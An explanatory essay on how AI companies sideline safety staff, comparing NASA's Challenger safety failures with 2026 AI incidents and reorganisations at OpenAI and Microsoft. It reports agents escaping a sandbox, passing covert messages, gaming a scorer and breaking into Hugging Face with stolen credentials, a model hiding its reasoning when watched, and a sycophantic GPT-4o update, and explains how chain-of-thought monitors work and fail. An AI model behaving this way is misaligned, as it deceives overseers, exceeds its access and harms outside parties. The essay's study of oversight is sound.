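# Why safety staff are removed from AI projects, and the proposals for keeping them

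## What safety staff do on an AI project and how they lose their place

Safety staff are the employees of an AI company whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of an AI system. They include researchers, engineers, evaluators and policy staff. AI companies have repeatedly dissolved, merged or reassigned safety teams, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has dismissed some of its safety researchers. Critics think managers push safety staff out for standing in the way of a release. The companies cite ordinary reorganisation or breaches of confidentiality. To judge between these accounts, a reader needs to know what the staff do and who has power over a release, but outsiders can see little of either.

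### From the first training run to the latest update

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, goes through roughly six overlapping stages: training, evaluation, internal deployment, release, operation and updates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is a timetable for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. OpenAI uses a coarser division into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

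Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards the successful attempts. Safety staff look for tasks that the model can pass by cheating, because rewarding cheating teaches the model to cheat more. They also help to build the sandboxes (sealed computing environments) used for training, and they monitor what the model does there. Monitoring became a larger part of their work after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) escaped their sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, a model in training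 got onto the live internet through a network misconfiguration. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

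One tool for this oversight is chain-of-thought monitoring. Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a second model, or sometimes a person, reads that text and flags problems such as a plan to cheat on the task. The method fails if the plan never appears in the text. Training can cause this, because a grader that penalizes suspicious reasoning may teach the model to leave it out and still cheat. For this reason, OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines keep the written reasoning away from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

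Evaluators run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by cyberattack or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To approximate what a determined attacker could do with the model, evaluators test a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools. They start with automated tests and, if the results are unclear, can add slower work such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, so a finding can stop work long before launch. In August 2026, OpenAI's evaluators could not rule out that Astra, then a forthcoming model, had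 reached Critical in cybersecurity, and the company paused all work on it that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. At this stage the model may already have access to the internet, staff messages, the company's code and parts of its infrastructure. Safety staff watch for attempts to get around security limits or send data where it should not go, and customers do not see any of this.

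At release, safety staff write up the test results and the safeguards, and outside testers may try to break both. After release the work changes character. OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety" teams that write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models and how the models behave, act against violators, and pass what they learn back to the teams that prepare the next model. Others investigate incidents or attack the company's own safeguards. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compared an automated attack system of its own with the bug bounties it had run against its biological-weapons filters from April to September 2026, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records. (A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a way through.)

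Updates then reopen questions the evaluators had settled, because a new feature, or permission for customers to retrain a model, can make old test results obsolete. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company decides at least every six months whether to revise the safety report on its most capable models, and it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

### Who can delay a release

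Responders can halt a single training run in minutes. Delaying a launch is another matter.

At OpenAI, evaluators' reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders from several departments. The group can recommend release, further tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. Under the 2025 framework, the group has no power to "filibuster", and leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and provides the resources for the safeguards. Above the chief executive, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI has since announced a rewrite of the framework. OpenAI's November 2026 account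 of the process still includes both bodies, but provides only that they "may" review and oversee the company's determinations.

Lower-level managers have a less visible influence. They decide how many people and days to give a test, and whether to investigate an odd result.

Anthropic gives more of a role to people outside management. If its case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The trust is a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board. Since April 2026 it may also request an outside review of these reports and has a say over who conducts it, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes.

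Elsewhere the written rules are thinner. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most of the policies leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues list as a limit of their method that a company might behave better or worse than its written policy.

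### The forms of removal

Safety staff can lose their place in at least seven ways, and how much of this outsiders can see varies greatly from one way to another. In the table below, a reporting line is the chain of managers a person answers to, who decide that person's pay, tasks and dismissal.

| What happens | What an outsider can observe | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The company dissolves a team | The team's name disappears; former members may write about it | Whether the work continues elsewhere, and with how many people |
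| Managers reassign its members | New job titles, often months late | How much of their week still goes to safety, and who wanted the move |
| The team's reporting line merges with research | An announcement with the new manager's name | Who wins when a test result and a launch date collide |
| The team loses computing power or access | Very little; perhaps fewer published results a year later | Which requests managers refused, and why |
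| The company dismisses a person | The fact, and two conflicting accounts | The evidence behind the decision |
| A person resigns under pressure | A farewell message | What managers said beforehand, and any contract that limits what the person may say now |
| A person lacks the clearance for secret work | Often nothing, including the project's existence | Who checks the system instead |

The most visible changes to a safety team are not necessarily the most harmful. A company can dissolve a team amid heavy press coverage and keep every member on the same work under another name. It can also keep a team on the organisation chart while denying it the resources it needs.

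Loss of access is especially hard to interpret, because good security also restricts access. OpenAI's 2025 framework limits access to systems and data by job function and need to know, which is a sensible precaution against theft. Employees may ask for a summary of test results unless the information is highly sensitive. A safety researcher who can no longer open a file may not know whether the cause is this rule or a manager who wanted fewer questions. Loss of computing power is similarly hard to interpret, because everyone in an AI company wants more of it. When OpenAI paused many workloads in August 2026 and began to move them to more secure environments, it said that safety and alignment work (research on making models act as people intend) would go first, but outsiders cannot check the order.

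When a company merges the reporting lines of its safety and research staff, it gives a public reason, which may be sincere. *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that OpenAI placed its safety department under a vice-president for research and safety in July 2026 so that safety engineers would have a say earlier in development. The company does not publish the decisions that would show whether they got it.

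When a company dismisses someone, the public often hears two accounts and sees no documents. After OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public in October 2026, one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had given him its reason orally and had put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI denied that the decision was about safety concerns and said it generally keeps individual employment matters private (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Such privacy usually protects employees too, but it makes a justified firing very hard to tell from retaliation, which is dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer inflicts because someone raised a concern. The reasons for a resignation can be even harder to establish if the person leaving has signed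 a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company.

The loss of safety staff is hardest to trace on projects that a government has classified. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may take part, so a safety researcher can lose their place without anybody deciding to remove them. Classification already limits some safety work. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that nobody can fully study the nuclear-weapons risk from its models outside a classified setting.

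### Why a deadline works against safety staff

A release date can squeeze safety work even when no one at the company dislikes that work. An on-time launch brings in customers and revenue at once, and everyone can see who delivered it. If two more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, the testing would prevent an accident in one launch out of a hundred. No one could tell which launch that was, because it would look the same as the 98 that would have been safe without the extra testing. In each of them, people would see a model that came out two weeks late and caused no trouble.

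OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Help Net Security reported that the stricter security rules led to significant costs and delays to research. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, said of the time needed to meet the new requirements: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads."

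An avoided accident sometimes becomes visible, usually because a similar one has already happened. OpenAI replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reported. This is unusually concrete evidence of the value of a safety team's work, but OpenAI has it only because its earlier safeguards failed.

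Competition adds to the pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models outpaced its ability to make them safe. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense with rivals "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. Around the time OpenAI adopted the framework, it was reported to have greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then a senior safety manager there, responded that automation had allowed "a good balance", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. He may well have been right,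 since an automated test can be both faster and better. The length of a review is one of the few measures of its quality available to outsiders, though a poor one.

Companies sometimes hold back models despite the pressure to release them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 over safety concerns, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI, at least, made its decision after its agents had caused public incidents, when the harm from an accident was no longer hypothetical.

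### The person and the post

The person who speaks up and the safety post can each need protection. The post is the job itself, including its duties, authority and reporting line, whoever holds it.

Some measures protect the staff member, such as rules against retaliation and channels for complaints. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower protection among the main ways to make a secretive industry more open, and OpenAI's framework allows any employee to report suspected violations of the framework. Protecting the position itself would involve measures such as requiring the company to appoint a risk officer, or guaranteeing the right to see test results before launch.

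Protecting a safety researcher's job doesn't necessarily protect the authority of the post, or the reverse. A rule against dismissal wouldn't stop a company from keeping an outspoken researcher on full pay in a job with no access to the next model. A company could also keep a post with an impressive title and fill it with someone who will never delay anything. When Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026, the company kept the post and appointed an interim successor, but by then the post reported to the head of research and safety. Whether that made it stronger or weaker depends on what the new manager does with it.

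People who want AI systems checked for danger disagree about who should do the checking and where they should work. Some would keep dedicated safety engineers for as long as a system is running, because faults and new kinds of misuse keep appearing after release. Others would place safety engineers in research and product teams, where they can change a design before it is settled. Advocates of secrecy would limit the most dangerous work to a small group with clearance, because each additional person who knows the details could leak them. Those who doubt that any employee can stay independent of an employer would rely on outsiders such as METR. METR staff spent six days in OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face incident, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

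## The case for keeping safety engineers once a system is running

The argument for keeping safety engineers on a running system is older than frontier AI, and much of the evidence for it comes from the Space Shuttle. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas burned through it. A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated the accident and devoted a chapter of its report to NASA's safety, reliability and quality assurance staff. Their job was to analyse hazards, work out how serious the failure of each part would be, and track problems until someone fixed them.

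### NASA's safety staff after the test flights

NASA declared the Shuttle operational in late 1982, after four test flights. *The Silent Safety Program*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that several safety offices then lost people or functions. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the booster rockets, lost more safety staff than it replaced. NASA headquarters went through several reorganisations and transfers. These changes were apparently made because NASA believed "routine" flights would need less safety work. The higher flight rate required more of it, because more flights produced more anomalies and someone had to understand each one before the next launch. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and had scheduled 15 for 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Managers Broke Oldest Rule in the Book* (1986).

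The chief engineer at headquarters had overall responsibility for safety, reliability and quality assurance, with a staff of 20. One of the 20 spent 25% of his time on these matters for the Shuttle and another spent 10%, about a third of one full-time job in total. The commission found other faults at the field centres, which had far more people. The Johnson Space Center in Houston had many safety engineers and contractors who lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware. At two other centres, safety staff reported to the people they were supposed to check. Most safety offices at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida reported to the supervisors who prepared the Shuttle for flight. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware.

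In a teleconference with Marshall on the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, objected to flying in the cold. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative, and the team that made the key decisions during the countdown did not include one either. The commission took up the subject only because it noticed, after many hours of testimony, that no witness had mentioned the safety staff approving or disapproving of anything.

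NASA had also let a useful safety panel lapse. The Crew Safety Panel brought together engineers, project managers and astronauts, and met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. NASA had expected to need it only during design, development and test flights. When its first chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged the panel into another group that did not take on its members or functions.

### How success uses up a safety margin

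The booster's designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. This was the worst damage found on a primary ring in that type of joint, yet it was not discussed at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. As more rings came back damaged, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered "acceptable", according to the commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*. Each safe landing showed only that the damage had not been fatal on that flight, but it seemed to support the new limit.

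The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, engineers and managers accepted a little more damage each time because the previous time had ended safely. Each step looked reasonable and followed the rules, and they did not knowingly risk the crew's lives. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a more general pressure in 1997. Managers look for lower costs and workers look for less effort, so an organisation drifts through many small adaptations towards the limit of safe operation, and may not know where that limit is until it has crossed it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. An organisation must keep enforcing limits on what its system does, and the enforcement weakens if nobody checks whether the original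 assumptions still hold.

If they are right, a running system needs someone who keeps checking it against its original limit and whose success does not depend on the next launch. At NASA, this would have taken little more than counting anomalies. The first nine Shuttle flights produced one O-ring anomaly in the type of joint that later failed. More than half of the next sixteen flights, ending with Challenger's last, had one. Nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, director of reliability and quality assurance at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said afterwards that if his staff had assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you."

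A trend analysis might also have led them to the cause. After the early flights, NASA had doubled the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. The commission thought this was a likely cause of the erosion. But in the summer of 1985, project staff told a senior NASA official that the higher pressure would minimise the erosion. By then NASA had used it on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded.

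### What AI adds to the argument

An AI model keeps changing after release through updates and new tools, whereas a Shuttle stayed recognisably the same machine from one flight to the next. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in about a year. A model's surroundings also change. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in warned against establishing security guarantees only once, since human error or several unrelated changes over a few weeks can open gaps.

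Many failures are also too rare to appear in tests. Suppose that a model fails dangerously once in every 100,000 tasks, and that evaluators run 10,000 independent tests that resemble real use. They have only about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.99999^10,000) of seeing the failure even once, and would need about 300,000 tests to raise that chance to 95%. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail dangerously about ten times a day.

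If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300 failures a day at a million tasks a day. Real use can be much heavier. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the spring of 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. If each of them had given it one task a week, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have meant about 700 failures a day. Evaluators are more likely to find failures if they concentrate on situations where they expect trouble, but that helps only with the kinds of trouble they have thought of.

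Much of the knowledge about past failures is in people's heads. In the foreword to NASA's *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988), the agency's new head of safety wrote that organisations forget lessons as management systems and key people change. Written records help, and NASA planned to keep its lessons in computer files, but an engineer who investigated one failure may recognise another from a detail that nobody thought worth recording.

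### The update that flattered its users

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff monitoring the model's use and user feedback could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

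OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release of an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users can favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy.

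The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour had a section against it, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the test results are good.

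These testers were experienced model designers, so the episode is better evidence for listening to human judgement than for keeping a separate safety team. It does support having people monitor a model after release, since those monitoring this one found the problem within two days. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. These should catch the same fault next time, but catching a fault that nobody has yet measured will again depend on someone finding the model a bit odd and being able to delay the launch.

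### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 was far more serious. It began in ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they found that they could leave each other messages in the internal store of software packages they all used. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

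The rare-failure calculation assumes that each task fails or succeeds independently, but these agents did not act independently. One of them set up the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 others had found it and joined in. When agents can learn from one another, a rare failure in one task can spread to hundreds, and small-scale tests will understate the danger even more than the calculation suggests.

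OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Agents in a training run first used the package store for messages in May, and late that month an internal team saw one of them using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents made the package store unavailable, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed the known holes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

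By the next day the agents had a new message board, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 16 July Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack by an unknown intruder. OpenAI's security tools raised the decisive alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Its responders had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

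In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the leaders of its early July response had not grasped the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. As with the O-rings, staff noticed an anomaly, judged it tolerable and carried on. But OpenAI's warnings fell within about six weeks, whereas the damaged O-rings came back over several years. Six weeks is a short time for people to get used to something, so poor communication between teams may explain more of this case than drift does.

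The agents were also running inside OpenAI, and the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. The case for keeping safety engineers has to cover internal use too, because engineers who started only when customers got access would have missed all of this.

OpenAI's own researchers contributed a good deal to the investigation that followed. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spoke in some depth with nine of them. One helped check 18.8 million further entries in the package store and confirmed that they did not look like deliberate messages. When METR pointed out that the first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI assembled a broader set of 1,196. Several researchers also told METR that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, before the July events. Tomek Korbak, the investigators'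 main technical contact at OpenAI, was among the three safety researchers the company later dismissed. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had worked on the investigation.

### How far the Shuttle comparison holds

The comparison between NASA and OpenAI is strongest on organisational faults. Both had people who knew about a problem and leaders who did not understand it. Both also had a schedule to keep and changed procedures while the system was in use.

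The technology differs more. NASA had 25 flights to learn from, whereas ChatGPT handles a vast number of conversations every day, so an AI company can study many small failures before a large one. It can also often undo its mistakes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, and a model does not wear out like a rubber seal. These differences favour a smaller safety staff for ordinary chatbot faults. They matter much less once agents can act on other people's computers, because OpenAI could not undo a break-in at another company.

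AI developers have another reason to keep more people, because they depend more than the shuttle's engineers did on watching what a system does in use. Nobody can inspect a frontier model and point to the part that will fail, whereas engineers understood the booster joint well enough to predict trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, recommended a redesign in October 1977, more than eight years before the accident, and called leaving the joint as it was "unacceptable".

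Ray's warnings also show a weakness in the case for more safety staff. His branch chief signed two memos about the joint, in 1978 and 1979, and the commission found no reply to either. NASA knew about the problem but had no one who would take it to a person with the power to stop a launch. Its safety offices were part of the problem. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring the offices responsible for individual parts of the Shuttle to report flight-safety problems and trends to the programme's managers in Houston. Johnson's own director of safety had submitted the change, and he later explained that the old requirements were not productive in the operational phase. At Marshall, problem reports still listed the booster joint as having a working backup seal after managers had accepted that it did not.

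The commission thought that a properly staffed and supported safety organisation "might well have" avoided these faults. NASA had no such organisation, so this judgement is hypothetical, and it depends on support as much as on staffing. Twice as many people responding to alerts at OpenAI on 27 June might have given the same advice.

### Could automated monitoring do the job?

That advice also supports automation. The security tool raised the alarm, but the humans let the run continue. Agents work through the night and much faster than people, and no safety team could read everything they write. OpenAI aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases, and its replay of the break-in suggests that its new monitoring would have raised the alarm in time.

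OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors in July but was not running them on these tests. Someone has to decide where monitors run and notice when a new kind of work isn't covered. The replay probably slightly overstates what the monitors would have caught at the time, because OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitoring better at detecting the kinds of behaviour that had occurred.

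Rare failures are also hard to detect without many false alarms. In the earlier example of ten dangerous failures among a million tasks a day, suppose a monitor catches nearly all of them and wrongly flags only one harmless task in a thousand. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about ten real ones. A company that stops work at every alarm will interrupt a lot of legitimate work, but if it raises the threshold for an alarm, it will miss more failures. People who understand the system have to choose that threshold and revise it when the model changes.

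Chain-of-thought monitoring may also become less reliable. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), OpenAI disclosed when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it detected that it was being watched. Korbak wrote that he had been warning for months about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning, The Indian Express reported.

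METR's investigation gives the most direct comparison of people and machines at this work, though it is only one investigation, it tested only one model, and a later model may do better. The three investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse the transcripts, and found that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the break-in, so METR could not rule out that the agents analysing the transcripts were misleading it. METR thought that a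 reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but it had six days to cover about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and could not have done so without the agents.

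## The case for moving safety staff into research and product teams

OpenAI's research on emotional reliance played no part in its release of the GPT-4o update that flattered users. One remedy is to give the researchers who do this work a say in release decisions. Another is to move them into the team that trains the model, where they might have questioned the reward for thumbs-up ratings before anyone used it. People who prefer the second remedy think a separate safety team is often the wrong design, even in a company that takes safety seriously.

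### What a separate team misses

Suppose a product team is building an assistant that reads a customer's email and acts on it. A safety engineer who works with the team can suggest in the first week that the assistant should always ask before sending a message, and the team changes the plan. A separate safety team that first sees the product three days before launch may find the same fault, but fixing it then means rewriting part of the product, so the product team will probably just add a warning to the settings menu. Meta gives early detection as a reason for overhauling its own reviews. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that the company wants to catch problems while engineers are writing the code.

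A separate team also knows less about what it is checking, just as Johnson's safety engineers knew less about Marshall's booster rockets. In an AI company, the people who chose the rewards for a training run have a fair idea of what the model might have learned to exploit. An evaluator who receives the finished model has to work this out from how the model behaves.

A separate safety team also affects how other staff work. If a launch needs the team's approval, product teams learn which answers get a form approved, and may bring in the reviewers as late as they can. Engineers who notice something odd may assume that the safety team already knows about it. The reviewers can also be overwhelmed by paperwork. Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and even 20,000 would mean 80 every working day. Protti says experts often spent hours gathering information and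 filling in forms before a review could start.

A separate team may also lack the resources or influence to do its job. Lawfare quotes Jan Leike, who co-led a dedicated safety research team at OpenAI, as saying after he resigned in 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute". Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes such teams as having to say "no" or "slow down" inside organisations that often don't want to hear it. Such friction became public at Google in 2020, when the company fired Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher.

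### What embedded staff lose

Embedded safety staff belong to the research or product team whose work they check, so they report to the manager whose deadline their checks could delay. Most safety offices at NASA's Kennedy Space Center had the same arrangement.

This matters even if the manager is neither careless nor hostile. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employer doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), which quotes him, adds that Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch, among other things. Krieger was talking about product staff who judge the risks of their own work, but a safety engineer who joins their team may well be evaluated the same way.

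Embedded staff also see only their own product. Suppose ten product teams each accept a 1% chance of a serious accident in the coming year, which each manager can defend as small. If the risks are independent, the company has accepted a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of at least one accident. Somebody has to look at all ten products to notice this. The same person might notice that two products are harmless separately but dangerous together, for instance if one lets an agent read private files and the other lets it publish to the web.

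Long-term research also suffers. A company with 30 safety staff and 15 products can assign two people to each product. If their product launches in six weeks, neither is likely to spend a year studying whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Yet chain-of-thought monitoring in every one of the company's products depends on the answer.

### Working with one team and reporting to another

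In a mixed design, safety staff work with a product or research team every day, but an independent head of safety hires them, sets their pay and decides when they move on. A safety engineer who finds a problem raises it with the product manager first, since most problems are easy to settle at that level. If the two can't agree, the engineer goes to the head of safety, who can take the matter to whoever decides on the release. The head hears from every team and can compare their risks. A small central group does the longer research projects, and people can move between this group and the product teams, which stops them from getting too attached to one launch.

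This combines early involvement with some independence, and on paper it is the most attractive of the three designs. But it takes more people than full embedding, and staff with two bosses can get conflicting instructions. Product engineers may stop inviting a colleague to meetings if they think everything said there will reach the head of safety. The arrangement is also only as independent as the head of safety. If that person reports to an executive who is also responsible for releasing models, the conflict of interest remains at the executive's level.

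### Telling integration from removal

A company that wants to improve its safety work and one that wants to reduce it can both announce that they are breaking up the safety team and moving its members into product teams, but what they do next should differ.

If the company is integrating the work, each of the old team's tasks, such as testing for cyberattacks or investigating complaints, has a named person responsible for it in the new arrangement. Making everyone responsible isn't enough, because then there is no particular person to ask why a test didn't happen.

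Test time should not shrink either. If the old team had three weeks to test a finished model and the embedded staff have three days, the company has probably cut some of the testing. If automation explains the difference, the company can support that explanation by publishing which tests it runs and their results.

The third sign is the power to delay a release. If a member of the old team could hold up a launch until a problem was fixed, someone outside the product manager's control should still be able to. A launch that such a person has delayed since the change would be better evidence than a policy that allows delays.

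These signs show how the new arrangement compares with the old one, so they are much less reassuring if the old team had little time and no power, as may have been the case at Microsoft.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 employees at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It was a separate team, but its work was already close to that of safety staff placed inside product teams. The company's Office of Responsible AI wrote principles, and the team showed product designers how to apply them. One former employee told Platformer that people would otherwise read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team also created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine the harm their products might do.

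In October 2022 a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, explained the decision in a meeting, in audio obtained by Platformer. He said the pressure from the chief technology officer and the chief executive to get OpenAI's latest models to customers was "very very high", and that much of the team would move elsewhere because of it. An employee asked him to reconsider, but he declined because the pressures hadn't changed. When employees asked about the team's future, he said it was "evolving" and that more of the energy would go into individual product teams.

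In one meeting, the same manager gave speed and integration as reasons. Both can be true, but the order suggests that speed mattered more. He first attributed the move to pressure to release, and mentioned the benefits of working in product teams only when employees questioned him. He was speaking to staff in private, which makes his remarks better evidence than a press statement.

Microsoft moved most of the team to other parts of the company. Those who stayed said they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, they learned on a call held by Montgomery's group that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

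Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, and Platformer counted three groups still working on AI risks. The company said its overall investment in responsible AI was rising and that over six years it had increased the number of people working on it, both in the office and across product teams. A central office alongside staff in product teams could be a version of the mixed design, but the company did not specify in its statement whom the product-team staff answered to. It also did not name anyone to take over the job of turning principles into design decisions, which employees saw as the gap.

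The team had little power to begin with, so it isn't clear how much Microsoft took away. In 2022 it tested Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work. According to employees, Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. On either account, the team identified the problem before launch but could not require Microsoft to adopt its solution.

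### Meta's Responsible AI team and its automated reviews

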